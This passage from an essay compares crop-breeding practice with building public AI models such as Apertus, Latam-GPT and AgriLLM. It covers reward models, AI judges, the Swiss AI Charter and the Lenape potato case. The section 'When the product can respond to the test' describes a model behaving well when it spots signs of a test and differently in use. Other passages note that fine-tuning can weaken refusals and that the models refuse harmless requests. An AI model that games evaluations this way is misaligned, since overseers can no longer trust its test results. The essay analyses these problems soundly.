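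In the 1980s UNDP called the normal-looking grain a "spectacular achievement" and thought the main remaining problem was persuading farmers to grow it. Farmers had little reason to, because the new maize still yielded less than ordinary maize and suffered more from insects and rot. Buyers would not pay extra for it because they could not tell the two apart. Families who grew maize to eat might have valued the protein, but the programme did little to teach them about it and hardly tested whether it improved their nutrition.

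CIMMYT closed the programme in the 1990s, when money was short. Borlaug kept the research going through a charity, Sasakawa Global 2000. In 2000 two CIMMYT scientists, S. K. Vasal and Evangelina Villegas, won the World Food Prize for their work on the maize, and donors paid for a second attempt in Africa. This time CIMMYT bred mostly hybrids and ran proper nutritional trials, but demand still did not appear and the funding shrank to very little.

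The decision of 1971 was reasonable given what nutritionists then believed. The worse mistake was continuing after 1975 without reconsidering whether more lysine was worth the lower yield. CIAT handled a similar doubt better. In the early 1980s it paused its cassava breeding because it was unsure that people would want more cassava. According to Kholová and colleagues, it resumed only after studies found a large and growing market, particularly in South-East Asia, and then redirected the breeding towards that region. A public AI model programme could write down at the start which findings would make it stop or change direction, so that the decision is not left to people whose jobs depend on the original goal.

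### Rewards as measured traits

Developers cannot read millions of replies to see whether they are helpful and honest, so they have a program give each reply a number, called a reward, and train the model to produce replies with higher rewards. For a mathematics problem, the program can check the answer. For most other requests, another AI model judges the reply. The reward plays the role of the trait a breeder measures, and selecting for it can also change anything correlated with it.

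The arithmetic is similar for AI models, though neither Kholová and colleagues nor the Apertus team makes this comparison. Suppose the judge's scores for a model's replies have a standard deviation of 1 point, the lengths of the replies have a standard deviation of 100 words, and the correlation between score and length is 0.4. If training moves the model towards higher-scoring replies and otherwise changes it as little as possible, each extra point in the average score adds about 40 words to the average reply, even if nobody rewards length.

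Xu and colleagues found a shift in the other direction while training Apertus 1.5. One stage rewarded correct answers, working code and following precise instructions, with no penalty for length. During that stage, the average length of the larger model's replies on three chat tests fell from 367 to 253 tokens. The next stage trained the model on preferred replies, and the average rose to 495.

Translation scores also changed in ways nobody had aimed for. The Swiss team wanted a model that was good at Switzerland's own languages, and succeeded early. The first 70-billion-parameter Apertus beat Meta's Llama 3.3 at translating between German and six forms of Romansh, though it usually scored lower on knowledge and reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces a open language model focused on transparency*. For version 1.5 the team added more Romansh training. The smaller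 model's score for Sursilvan, a Romansh variety, rose from 51.4 to 62.2 on a measure of how closely the characters match a reference translation. Its score for Serbian in Cyrillic script fell from 54.9 to 8.2. So much changed between the two versions that we can't tell from these scores whether the Romansh training caused the drop. The model may simply have started to answer in the Latin alphabet, which this measure would count as almost completely wrong.

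An AI judge can itself be a poor measure of quality. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared AI judges' marks for university-level mathematical proofs with the consensus of human markers. Some judges marked far too generously, and their marks had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the human ones. In the breeder's equation, accuracy multiplies the gain, so training on such a judge would produce about half the improvement in real quality that a perfect judge would. The rest of the selection would favour whatever else the judge rewards. Agreement with the human markers fell for every major model when the judges were given a marking scheme written for the particular course. Judges explicitly told to penalise overly advanced methods marked much as before. Anyone who gives an AI judge a written list of values should check that the list changes its marks.

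Side effects are not inevitable, however. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that devised training methods against ten known alignment failures. The methods removed much of the bad behaviour while largely preserving the models' general abilities, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the same tests, the agents' methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, usually within one working day. All ten failures were already defined well enough to measure, and the researchers running the agents still want them to get better at finding subtle failures. If this kind of work becomes cheap, a public programme will find it harder to decide which values to instil than to instil them.

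### The Swiss AI Charter

The Apertus team decided in public what to select for. For ordinary requests, they used a reward model that other developers had trained on 26 million comparisons between replies (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). They did not trust such a general source on controversial topics, because what people want from a chatbot differs between countries and cultures, so they wrote the Swiss AI Charter for those topics.

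The charter has eleven articles and is just over two pages long. It draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and respect for several languages. Its articles cover accuracy, courtesy, the refusal of harmful requests, group decisions, long-term consequences and the limits of professional advice. Article 10 requires that humans keep ultimate control and, with no parallel in crop breeding, that the model develop no interest in preserving itself or gaining power.

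The team then recruited 163 Swiss residents through an online panel and a university laboratory, and asked how far chatbots should follow each article. Average agreement was 97.3 percent among those who passed an attention check and took a side. Agreement was lowest, at 92.6 percent, for the article on professional advice. Hernández-Cano and colleagues concluded that the charter captures shared Swiss values.

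The survey supports a weaker claim. Few people anywhere would object to clear answers or good manners, and nobody outside Switzerland took part, so the results cannot show that the values are distinctively Swiss. The main question also presented one article at a time, so it did not show how respondents would weigh conflicting aims, for example when a frank answer about a medicine would help most of the people who ask but endanger a few. A second task came closer by asking respondents to rank the articles. They ranked verified facts and sound reasoning far ahead, and also rated human control and the prevention of harm as important. Collective decision-making and the handling of value conflicts came near the bottom. But the judge's instructions contained the charter without the ranking, so the judge could weigh the articles differently from the respondents.

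That judge was Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It received the charter, a question and a reply, and rated the reply from 1 to 9 without giving reasons. To check the judge, the team had the same model make good answers progressively worse and tested whether its ratings fell. This shows that the judge can detect deliberate damage, but not whether Swiss residents would prefer the replies it rates highest. The team could have tested that by showing its respondents pairs of replies.

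Version 1.5 uses the charter differently. The model answers a prompt, and a newer Qwen model compares the answer with the charter and suggests improvements. Adding those suggestions to the prompt changes the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its original answer. The team then trains the model to produce the new probabilities without the suggestions. This stage used 8,354 English prompts about safety and took two hours on 128 chips. Xu and colleagues measured how well the models followed the charter after each stage of post-training.

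| After this stage | 8-billion model | 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Example conversations | 33.4 | 41.7 |
| Tasks with checkable answers | 34.3 | 50.9 |
| Preferred replies | 56.8 | 72.2 |
| Charter training | 66.7 | Not used |

Most of the smaller model's improvement came before the charter training, and the larger model scored higher without any charter training. The stage that produced most of that improvement used a judge that rated only helpfulness. The team had earlier averaged ratings for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, in effect an index with equal weights. It dropped the other three to save time because all four were highly correlated. Either the charter mostly requires what any good assistant does, or the test mostly measures general polish. In either case, the charter's particular text seems to have had a modest effect on the models so far.

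The engineers also decided some important trade-offs themselves. In one experiment, the model followed the charter better when it criticised its own answers than when the Qwen judge did, with a win rate of 73.2 percent against 67.4, but it lost about 3 percent in mathematics, and the team chose the Qwen judge. The team left charter training out of the larger model because mathematics scores had dropped. After the release it traced that drop to a configuration error, and with the error fixed, the training improved charter scores by 2.4 percent. These choices may well have been right, but nobody had surveyed Swiss residents on how much mathematical ability they would give up for a model that follows the charter more closely. The team did publish its choices, so others can object to them.

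Both models also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A nurse who asks about overdoses may be refused an answer because of this caution, which mainly benefits other people. A public programme could put this kind of choice to a representative sample of citizens. It could show them two versions of a model, one that refuses more and one that helps more, and tell them how often each makes mistakes.

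Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the Swiss AI Initiative planned to open the charter to broad participation. Xu and colleagues still cite the first release's charter for version 1.5. In September 2026 the team announced that it would also take public input from users of Lumo, an AI assistant from the Swiss company Proton, who can volunteer feedback to improve Apertus (Netzwoche, *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen*, 2026). Complaints about real replies can expose faults that a survey about principles would miss. But volunteers are rarely typical users, and people who never use the assistant also have an interest in how it behaves.

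### When the product can respond to the test

A potato contains the same amount of a compound whether or not a laboratory measures it. Breeders can still be misled, for example when a susceptible plant looks resistant because no disease reached the plot. In that case, the breeder can infect the plot on purpose and look again.

Plant populations adapt to inspection over many generations. In Asian rice fields, farmers who weeded by hand pulled out the barnyard grass they could recognise, so the plants that survived to set seed looked more and more like rice. Training can similarly favour replies that merely satisfy the judge, without any planning by the model.

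Unlike barnyard grass, which looks the same to every inspector, a model behaves differently depending on the text it receives. A capable model may behave well when that text contains signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario or a familiar benchmark question, and differently when it doesn't. In the breeder's terms, the correlation between behaviour under test and behaviour in use could fall as training goes on. Further selection on test results would then improve those results but do little to improve behaviour in use.

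This problem especially affects Article 10 of the Swiss charter. A judge will rate a reply highly if it disclaims any interest in power, but the judge rates only the text, which doesn't show what the model would do with software tools and a long task. This matters little for the current Apertus models, because they are weak at such tasks. The developers of a public frontier model would need other evidence, including trials without the usual signs of a test and studies of the model's internal computations. If the weights were open, outside researchers could carry out those studies too.

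## Fitting a shared product to local conditions

A variety can score well on every trait its breeders chose and still do badly in fields unlike the ones where they tested it. Breeders call this genotype-by-environment interaction (a genotype is a plant's genetic make-up). Where the interaction is strong, the variety that yields most in one place may yield least in another.

### One average, two kinds of field

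Breeders measure the interaction by splitting each yield into four parts:

yield = mean + variety + place + interaction

The mean covers all varieties and places together. The variety part is the difference between a variety's own average and that mean, and the place part is the same difference for a place. The interaction is whatever remains. In this invented example, yields are in tonnes a hectare:

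| | Irrigated land | Dry land | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety A | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Variety B | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.75 |

The overall mean is 3.875 tonnes. Variety A averages 0.125 tonnes more than that and irrigated land 1.375 more, so without any interaction between variety and land, A would yield 5.375 tonnes on irrigated land. It actually yields 6, so the interaction adds 0.625 tonnes there, and it subtracts the same amount from A's yield on dry land. The interaction is five times as large as A's 0.125-tonne advantage over the mean, so a farmer choosing between A and B should give much more weight to the kind of land than to the varieties' averages.

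A programme that releases only the variety with the higher average yield will pick A, and every dry-land farmer who grows it instead of B will harvest a tonne less per hectare. A has the higher average only where more than 40 percent of the area is irrigated. If the irrigated and dry areas are equal, releasing both varieties raises the average to 4.5 tonnes per hectare.

But a second variety has to justify its cost. On 5,000 hectares of dry land, growing B instead of A produces 5,000 more tonnes a year, worth $1 million at $200 a tonne. On 50 hectares the gain is worth only $10,000 a year, which won't pay for a breeder. And if B yielded only 1.5 tonnes a hectare on dry land, nobody would need it, because A would yield more in both places. There would still be an interaction, since A's lead would differ between the two places.

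Breeders also have to decide where to do the selecting. The formula for correlated response helps here, if we treat yield on the research station as trait X and yield on farms as trait Y. With equal selection intensity, dividing the farm gain from selecting on the station by the gain from selecting on farms gives:

relative gain = r(A) × h(X) / h(Y)

Stations have level fields and careful staff, so heritability is usually higher there than on farms. If h, the square root of heritability, is 0.7 on the station and 0.5 on farms, selecting on the station works better whenever the genetic correlation between station and farm performance exceeds about 0.71. At a correlation of 0.3, it delivers 42 percent of the gain from selecting on farms. A central programme can therefore serve distant farmers well if varieties rank in much the same order on its fields as on theirs.

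### Wheat travelled well and maize did not

Norman Borlaug wanted to modernise farming in developing countries and thought widely adapted varieties were the most likely way to do it, according to HistPhil's *The Green Revolution* (2016). His successors at CIMMYT still send free sets of new wheat lines to hundreds of partners. *Target Population of Environments for Wheat Breeding in India* explains that the partners grow the lines, keep the promising ones and are asked to return their results. The network tests wheat at nearly 700 sites in more than 90 countries (IFPRI's *Crop research needs a system of integrated labs across the globe*). More than half of all wheat varieties released worldwide have some of the network's material in their pedigree, according to *Harnessing translational research in wheat for climate resilience*.

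Wheat is a poor guide to other crops, though. HistPhil attributes wheat's unmatched range to the physiology of spring wheat and warns against treating it as a model for future research. Even for wheat, scientists exaggerated some claims. Borlaug and Indian wheat scientists argued that breeders could achieve wide adaptation by selecting only in fertile, irrigated fields. In a dissertation on their programme, Baranski found that scientists also claimed high yields for the resulting varieties on poor land, in many cases wrongly.

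CIMMYT had much more trouble with maize. Tropical maize grows mostly on rain-fed land that varies in altitude, soil and rainfall. The plants also respond to day length, so a variety may grow differently when planted farther north or south. People want different grain for tortillas, porridge and animal feed. Farmers had spent thousands of years selecting landraces for particular valleys, and many of these succumbed to unfamiliar pests and diseases when grown elsewhere.

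In 1967 CIMMYT and a Mexican agricultural college began Plan Puebla, a project to raise maize yields in the Mexican highlands. Mexico already had more than two decades of modern maize research. Yet the scientists found no improved open-pollinated variety or hybrid that beat the farmers' own varieties where those farmers had developed them, Derek Byerlee and Greg Edmeades report in their chapter on CIMMYT's maize research in the volume edited by Curry and Lorek. Trials that compared the improved varieties only with each other would not have shown this.

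### Dividing the world into mega-environments

CIMMYT responded by breeding for groups of similar places, which it called mega-environments. For maize, each covered more than a million hectares with similar climate, diseases and grain preferences, often spread over several countries. The minimum size follows from the arithmetic above, because a group has to be large enough to justify a separate breeding effort. For wheat, CIMMYT introduced the idea in 1988 and eventually defined twelve groups.

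The centre also moved its maize breeders closer to farmers. A programme in Thailand bred for resistance to downy mildew, mainly an Asian problem, and produced the widely grown Suwan varieties. CIMMYT built a station near Harare, Zimbabwe, in 1985 and moved its Central American programme from Mexico to Guatemala around the same time. A programme in the Andes bred maize with the floury grain that people there prefer.

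*Genetic Yield Gains In CIMMYT's International Elite Spring Wheat Yield Trials* (Crespo-Herrera, Crossa and colleagues, 2017) measured yield gains from wheat breeding in three mega-environments, using eight years of trials with 50 entries each. The first entry at every site was a local check, a comparison variety that the local partner chose and often the best on sale there. Every trial also included Attila, an older variety widely grown in India. The table shows the yearly gain of the best tenth of the lines relative to the local check and to Attila.

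| Mega-environment | Gain over Attila | Gain over the local check |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigated | 1.63% | 0.72% |
| Dry | 2.7% | 0.41% |
| Hot | 0.31% | 1.0% |
| All three | 1.67% | 0.53% |

Breeders seemed to make the fastest progress on dry land when compared against Attila, but the slowest there when compared against the varieties that local partners chose. Part of the reason is that new races of yellow rust, a fungal disease, had begun to attack Attila, which made it easier to beat. The local varieties are the better comparison for a farmer deciding whether to switch. In the latest of the eight trials, the correlation between yields on irrigated and dry land was only 0.4, and neither correlated significantly with yields in the hot environment.

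The trials mainly targeted irrigated land, and CIMMYT received only about half of the results. Partners whose trials failed are probably less likely to report them, so the missing results may differ from the reported ones.

### Letting farmers choose

Even a mega-environment contains many kinds of farm. From the late 1970s CIMMYT's social scientists worked with farmers, who noticed things that yield trials don't measure. In southern Africa, farmers needed maize that ripened early because food ran short before harvest and many planted late for lack of labour or oxen. In Malawi, women cared about grain texture and how easily the kernels came off the cob.

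Breeders made testing with farmers routine through mother-baby trials. Researchers grow the full set of candidate varieties in one "mother" trial, while nearby farmers each grow a few of them in a "baby" trial, using their own methods. Men and women rate the plants in the field and the grain in the kitchen, and breeders use the ratings when deciding which varieties to release.

*Data-driven decentralized breeding increases prediction accuracy in a challenging crop production environment* (de Sousa, van Etten and colleagues, 2021) describes an Ethiopian experiment that tested whether results from farms predict crop performance better than results from research stations. The researchers began by growing 400 durum wheats on stations. They then selected 41 and gave each of 1,165 farmers three of these plus a commercial variety. One statistical model predicted the wheats' rankings on farms from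 their genes and the station results. Another used farm results and local climate.

The measure of accuracy was Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for guessing. For yield, the farm model scored 0.109, more than double the station model's 0.046, which was close to zero. Leaving ties aside, the station model would put two wheats in the right order about 52 percent of the time and the farm model about 55 percent. For farmers' overall opinion of the wheats, the figures were about 57 and 63 percent. In the season with the most farms, the two models were almost equally accurate on yield.

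The farm model was also trained on the same kind of fields it predicted, and it used a different statistical method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of place. Still, it shows that a station result can provide little information about a particular field, even when the station and the farm are in the same mega-environment.

In a barley experiment in Syria, breeders and farmers each selected lines both on research stations and in village fields, and the researchers grew the chosen lines the following year. Ceccarelli, Grando and colleagues report in *A methodological study on participatory barley breeding II. Response to selection* that where the lines were selected made more difference than who selected them. Breeders' and farmers' choices seldom differed in yield. When they did, breeders had chosen better for the station and farmers for their own fields.

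The benefit of farmer selection also varies between countries. In *Farmer participation in barley breeding in Syria, Morocco and Tunisia* (2001), the same group found that breeders and farmers picked many of the same lines in Morocco but very few in Syria or Tunisia. A programme could run a small comparison like this before paying for farmer selection everywhere.

Farmers who help to choose a variety may also spread it. In Peru in the 1980s, farmers tested candidate potatoes for three years and kept half of each harvest. Their choice, Canchan-INIA, was officially released in 1990, with seed the farmers supplied after frost ruined the national programme's seed plot. *Potato and sweetpotato breeding at the International Potato Center* reports that the variety covered about 58,000 hectares by 2007, compared with a forecast of 10,000 by 2006. Farmer testing explains at most part of this spread,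 since the potato may just have been very good.

### Which languages a public model covers

A language model's closest equivalent to a field is the combination of a language, a task and a user's circumstances. Model builders usually start with the language, and public programmes differ considerably in how many languages they include.

About a fifth of Prelude's 10 trillion training tokens are in some 35 languages other than English, and the rest are English, mathematics and code. That averages about 57 billion tokens per language, though there is far more German text to collect than Maltese. OpenEuroLLM includes every official and co-official language of the European Union.

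Apertus spreads its text much more thinly. The first version drew on 1,811 languages and gave about 40 percent of its 15 trillion tokens to languages other than English, an average of roughly 3 billion tokens each. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that post-training covered 149 languages and that their tests of culture, knowledge and instruction-following covered 94. For more than 1,600 languages, pretraining included some text but post-training included no examples of conversation. The number of training languages, like the number of countries that received seed, doesn't show whether the product is useful to the people it reaches.

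Scores for individual languages can also move in opposite directions. Apertus 1.5 improved in one form of Romansh but got much worse in Cyrillic Serbian, and an average of the two would have shown a moderate decline.

### Whether local training helps

Latam-GPT allows a fairly direct test of local adaptation because Meta released its own assistant built from the same starting weights. In *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, vgaraujov compared the two, along with Google's newer and smaller Gemma 4. The scores are percentages.

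| Test, all in Spanish | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO, Latin American culture | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 |
| Trueque, Latin American culture | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 |
| MMLU-ProX, knowledge and reasoning | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 |
| MGSM, school mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 |

The regional training seems to have caused a small gain in regional knowledge and a large loss elsewhere. CHOCLO has more than 100,000 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain Latam-GPT's 1.9-point lead over Meta's assistant. But Latam-GPT's developers made that test, which may favour the topics they collected. Trueque has only 500 questions, so chance could explain the gap between Latam-GPT and Llama, but not Gemma's lead over both.

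The break-even calculation for the two varieties also works here if we pretend that a point on one test is worth a point on the other. Latam-GPT scores 1.9 points higher than Llama on CHOCLO and 15.7 points lower on MMLU-ProX. About 89 percent of a user's requests would have to be about regional culture before Latam-GPT did better overall. A service could instead send only the cultural questions to Latam-GPT, as a farmer with two kinds of land might plant a different variety on each.

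The blogger suspects catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new material. The tests can't confirm this because the Latin American team has not released the version of the model from after its regional pretraining but before its instruction training. Poor example conversations in the instruction training could have caused some of the damage.

Adaptation has worked better for Basque. Latxa, another model built on Llama 3.1 70B, clearly outperforms Meta's own assistant on Basque tests and in Basque conversation, according to *Latxa-Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct Overview*, a summary by the hosting company Featherless. The first Apertus, which the Swiss trained from scratch, likewise beat a Llama model at Romansh. Local work probably helps most in the languages the general model was trained on least. Llama had already been trained on a great deal of Spanish, though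 Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities* estimates that Spanish and Portuguese make up only 2 to 3 percent of the training material in existing models.

None of these cases shows whether a model trained from scratch for a region beats a general model adapted with the same data. A fair trial would give two teams the same regional text and the same budget. The team adapting a general model would have a large advantage, because another developer has already paid for most of that model's training. But the adapted model would also inherit the older model's limits, and vgaraujov points out that regional data cannot make a 2024 model as good as a 2026 one. That strengthens the case for keeping the regional data and reusing it with newer models.

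Singapore's SEA-LION project has already made such a move. It serves a region with many more widely spoken languages and scripts than Latin America, so a single regional score would hide even more.

### AgriLLM and the cheaper kinds of adaptation

AgriLLM, the farming model among the products of CGIAR's AI Hub, has more than fifteen partners, including CGIAR. An office of the United Arab Emirates' Presidential Court set it up with the technology company AI71. The model is adapted from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, according to Featherless' *AgriLLM 3.3-70B*.

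AI71 used a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, or adapter. Suppose one table of weights has 8,192 rows and columns, or about 67 million numbers. Retraining all of them takes a lot of computing power. LoRA instead trains two smaller tables, one 8,192 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,192, and adds their product to the original weights. The two tables hold 262,144 numbers, or 0.4 percent of the original number. One copy of a large model can therefore serve many regions, each with its own adapter, and an operator can remove an adapter that works badly.

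AgriLLM also looks up passages in a library of checked agricultural documents and adds them to the prompt (Jones-Garcia, 2025, *Introducing AgriLLM*). This suits facts that change by place or season, such as planting dates and approved pesticides, because an editor can correct a document in minutes without retraining the model. Scientists, extension experts and farm practitioners met to write questions and answers as training examples (CGIAR, *AgriLLM writeshops*).

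Farm advice needs local testing more than most uses of AI do, because a reply in perfect Swahili can still recommend a maize variety that fails at the farmer's altitude. According to CGIAR, the partners launched a first version of AgriLLM in December 2025, with more evaluation to follow. IFPRI's *Beyond the model* argues that developers of such tools should measure who benefits and who is left out, rather than assume the benefits are fair. The evaluation could start by having extension workers in each region grade AgriLLM's answers to questions their own farmers have asked against the advice they would have given.

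### What should change from place to place

Andean farmers could reasonably want floury maize when others did not, but the safe limit for a poison in potatoes should not depend on local taste. Most of what a public model does can be divided in the same way. Language, units, forms of address, crop calendars and applicable law should fit the user's location, while honesty about uncertainty, refusal to help with serious violence and acceptance of human control should be the same everywhere.

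Some requests for local behaviour deserve suspicion. A ministry that pays for an adapter may want it to avoid criticising the government, and may call this respect for local culture. Adapters should suit the people who use the model, and whoever decides the shared model's values should also decide which of those values a local team may change.

Further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when every new example is harmless and the team only wants to improve the model's Swahili. Breeders call this kind of side effect a correlated response. The same weights affect both how a model phrases a reply and whether it refuses, so training that changes one can shift the other. Adapters also carry this risk, although removing an unmerged adapter restores the original model. Having the model look up documents instead leaves its weights unchanged, but a bad document can still lead to a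 dangerous answer.

The version of a model that a team adapts also matters. AgriLLM's developers started with one that Meta had already trained as an assistant, so they had safety behaviour to preserve. Latam-GPT was built from the base model, which had none. Its model card on Hugging Face leaves filters, evaluation and usage limits to whoever builds a product with it, and a small clinic is unlikely to have anyone who can do that work.

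A local team can mix safety examples into its training data, then repeat the original safety tests in both English and the local language. Apertus 1.5's charter training used only English prompts, so its developers should not assume the effect carries over equally to Romansh or Amharic. For a public frontier model, an accidental loss of refusals could be much more dangerous. Its operator could keep the weights, accept adapters from local teams and run each one only after testing it. Local teams would lose some independence, but they would not need to own the hardware.

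### A procedure for public models

A public model programme can borrow much of its procedure from crop trials. It should first group users by their needs rather than by country, because needs can differ within a country and be shared across borders. Each group should be specific enough to test, such as "nurses in rural Peru who ask about medicines by voice, in Quechua", rather than as broad as "Spanish speakers".

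Thirty languages and five tasks make 150 groups, too many to test separately on most budgets. Breeders merge sites where varieties rank in the same order, and a model programme can merge groups in the same way. Danish and Norwegian official letters, for example, can share one test if several models rank in the same order on both, but they need separate tests if the order differs.

Local people should write the test questions, because translated questions carry over the assumptions of the country they came from. *La Leaderboard* shows that a community can do this at a useful scale. Its first version tested 50 models on 66 datasets in Basque, Catalan, Galician and several varieties of Spanish. Where no test exists, a programme could copy the Ethiopian trial by having each volunteer ask a question and rank three unlabelled answers from best to worst. One answer should come from whatever that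 group uses now, to serve as the baseline, like the local check in a wheat trial.

The programme should publish the worst group's result next to the average. When tests are small, however, a group can score worst by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60 percent in each of 20 languages, and it is tested on 100 questions in each. The lowest of the 20 scores will be about 51 percent on average. The programme should therefore retest the apparent worst group with new questions before it spends money on a fix.

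The programme also should not simply pick the model whose worst result is highest. In the example of the two varieties, that rule would mean choosing B, which yields at least 3 tonnes everywhere, and irrigated farmers would lose 1.5 tonnes a hectare. Publishing both figures shows what is lost whichever model the programme chooses, and whether a second model or an adapter would be worth its cost.

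Someone in each region has to do this work and send back the results. Wheat breeders ask for data with every set of seed they send out, but about half of it never arrives. The arrangement for open models is weaker, because nobody who downloads one has to report how it performed in a language such as Quechua. According to research reviewed in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), users also work intensively with a new model and then move on to newer ones.

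A public grant to a local team could pay for that report. It could cover salaries, computing time and fees for the people who write and mark questions, with part of it paid when the results arrive. Testing networks are easy to cut when budgets shrink. *Spatial analysis to support geographic targeting of genotypes to environments* (Hyman, Hodson and Jones, 2013) describes how international crop trials declined after the Cold War as rich countries reduced their contributions, which made it harder to supply farmers with varieties suited to their land.

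Local teams also need to be free to report when the shared model fails. If it does worse in Quechua than the tool nurses already have, the team should be free to recommend the existing tool, and the programme should keep paying for the tests.

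## Testing for harm before release

Yield trials show where a variety grows well. Most countries also require official checks before anyone may sell seed of a new variety of a major crop, and each check guards against a particular kind of harm.

An examiner first checks that the variety is new and consistent. In these tests of distinctness, uniformity and stability, the examiner grows it next to the most similar existing varieties, usually for two seasons, and compares features such as height, leaf shape and flowering date. Officials test its value for cultivation and use by growing it at several sites for two or more seasons alongside varieties already on sale. A national release committee then considers all the results and decides whether to approve the variety.

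After approval, officials check the seed itself. Inspectors walk the fields where growers multiply it, and laboratories test samples from the bags. European Union rules, for example, require at least 85 percent of certified wheat seed to germinate. When seed crosses a border, plant-health officers check it for pests and diseases and may quarantine it.

| Check | What officials examine | Harm it guards against |
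|---|---|---|
| Distinctness, uniformity and stability | Whether the plants differ from known varieties, look alike and breed true | Farmers buying an old variety under a new name, or a mixture |
| Value for cultivation and use | Yield, disease resistance and quality, compared with current varieties | Farmers switching to something worse |
| Release committee | All the trial results together | One good result hiding a serious weakness |
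| Seed certification | Seed fields and samples from bags | Fake, mixed, dead or diseased seed |
| Plant-health inspection | Seed crossing a border | A new pest or disease entering the country |

Checks on new crop varieties before release mostly concern performance and identity, and few would reveal that a food is unsafe to eat. Canada has government-run trials for its major field crops, in which chemists analyse the grain and pathologists test for disease resistance, according to the National Research Council's *Safety of Genetically Engineered Foods* (2004). Experts from industry, government and universities then decide whether the variety is good enough to register. In the United States, regulators do not assess the safety of conventionally bred varieties before release, and breeders largely monitor themselves.

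New varieties get this light treatment because people have eaten the parent crops for centuries and breeders usually measure the toxins they know a crop contains. Breeders also discard nearly everything they grow, often starting with 2,000 sister lines to get one variety. But most of those lines fail on yield, disease or appearance, and a plant can do well on all three because it is poisonous to insects.

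Celery, for example, makes irritant chemicals called psoralens, and plants with more of them suffer less damage and look better in shops. The National Research Council reports that workers who picked or packed such celery sometimes developed severe skin reactions in bright sunlight. A safety test that looked only at people eating the celery could have missed this. Testing only for the parents' known toxins can also miss harms. When researchers crossed the ordinary potato with a wild relative, *Solanum brevidens*, the offspring contained a toxin that neither parent made.

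### The Lenape potato

In the 1960s the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and Pennsylvania State University bred Lenape, a potato for making chips. Frying potatoes need plenty of solid matter and little free sugar, which browns too quickly in hot oil, and Lenape did well on both counts. USDA released it in 1967 and thanked the Wise Potato Chip Company for helping to test it, according to Doyle's *Potential Food Safety Problems Related to New Uses of Biotechnology*.

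One of Lenape's ancestors was a wild potato, *Solanum chacoense*, which the breeders used to improve yield, solids and chipping quality. All potatoes contain glycoalkaloids, bitter compounds that protect them from insects and fungi. The best known is solanine. Sinden, Sanford and Webb report in *Genetic and Environmental Control of Potato Glycoalkaloids* that this wild species generally contains 5 to 100 times as much of these compounds as cultivated potatoes. The individual plant used to breed Lenape is no longer available for testing, but indirect evidence points to it as the source of the problem.

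Growers in the United States and Canada were soon planting Lenape for seed potatoes. Canada registered it on 10 April 1969, according to the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Registered Variety*. That year a potato breeder in Ontario ate some Lenape potatoes twice and felt sick both times. The breeder sent a sample to Ambrose Zitnak, a biochemist at the University of Guelph, who found very high levels of glycoalkaloids.

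Potatoes usually contain 1 to 15 mg of glycoalkaloids per 100 grams, and the generally accepted safety limit is 20 mg. Lenape averaged 27 mg at ten places in Canada. In 1970 researchers grew it and other varieties at 39 places in the United States, with these results in mg per 100 grams:

| Variety | Average | At the worst sites |
|---|---|---|
| Lenape | 29 | 65 |
| Kennebec | 9.7 | Above 20 at three sites |
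| Red Pontiac | 4.3 | No more than 9 |

Sinden and colleagues note that doctors and researchers have attributed illnesses, and a few deaths, to potatoes with more than 28 mg. Lenape's average was therefore high enough to worry about, and its worst crops were potentially dangerous.

Doyle reports some resistance to withdrawing Lenape, but USDA and the Pennsylvania Agricultural Experiment Station withdrew it in February 1970. They said it had about twice the glycoalkaloids of commercial potatoes. The 39-site trial suggests this was an underestimate. They also warned that whole Lenape potatoes, boiled or baked, "might produce discomfort or even illness".

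According to Wang's 1970 doctoral thesis, *Glycoalkaloid and Demethyl Sterol Content in Some Potato Varieties and Clones*, breeders at the time judged new potatoes mainly on solids, yield, disease resistance, processing and flavour, and sometimes overlooked the toxin. Wang also tested whether people could taste it. A panel of 24 could not tell peeled Lenape, with 8.3 mg of the toxin per 100 grams, from peeled Russet Burbank, with 0.8 mg. Lenape's outer layer, which the panel did not eat, had about 70 mg.

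Wang then added glycoalkaloids to plain potato flakes. Tasters significantly rejected the flakes at 25 mg but not at 15 mg, which Wang treated as the safety limit. A potato could therefore be unsafe without tasting bad enough for people to reject it, and Wang recommended a chemical test before each new lot went on sale.

### What happened and what people later said happened

The documented harm from the Lenape potato is small. The scientific accounts describe one person in Canada who fell ill after eating it. Koerth-Baker (2013) writes in *The case of the poison potato* that several of the first people to eat Lenape, mostly breeders and others in the industry, had severe nausea. The article also lists convulsive twitching and rare deaths, but as possible effects of green potatoes in general.

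Other websites then linked these symptoms to Lenape. Grist's *Potato bred to make perfect potato chips will kiiiiiill you* attributes them to the few people who ate it, and Gizmodo's *The Potato That Killed!* claims that some of those people had convulsions. Neither Sinden and colleagues nor the National Research Council reports any death or convulsion from Lenape. A group of schoolboys did fall ill from potatoes high in solanine, but Smithsonian Magazine's *Horrific Tales of Potatoes That Caused Mass Sickness and Even Death* traces their illness to a bag left in storage from the previous summer term.

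### What potato breeders did next

Almost any chemical test would have caught Lenape. Its lowest reading in the 39-site trial was 16 mg, twice the average of the other five varieties. A variety nearer the limit is harder to judge. Kennebec exceeded the 20 mg limit at three of the 39 sites. If testers had chosen five of the 39 sites at random, they would have missed all three about 65 percent of the time.

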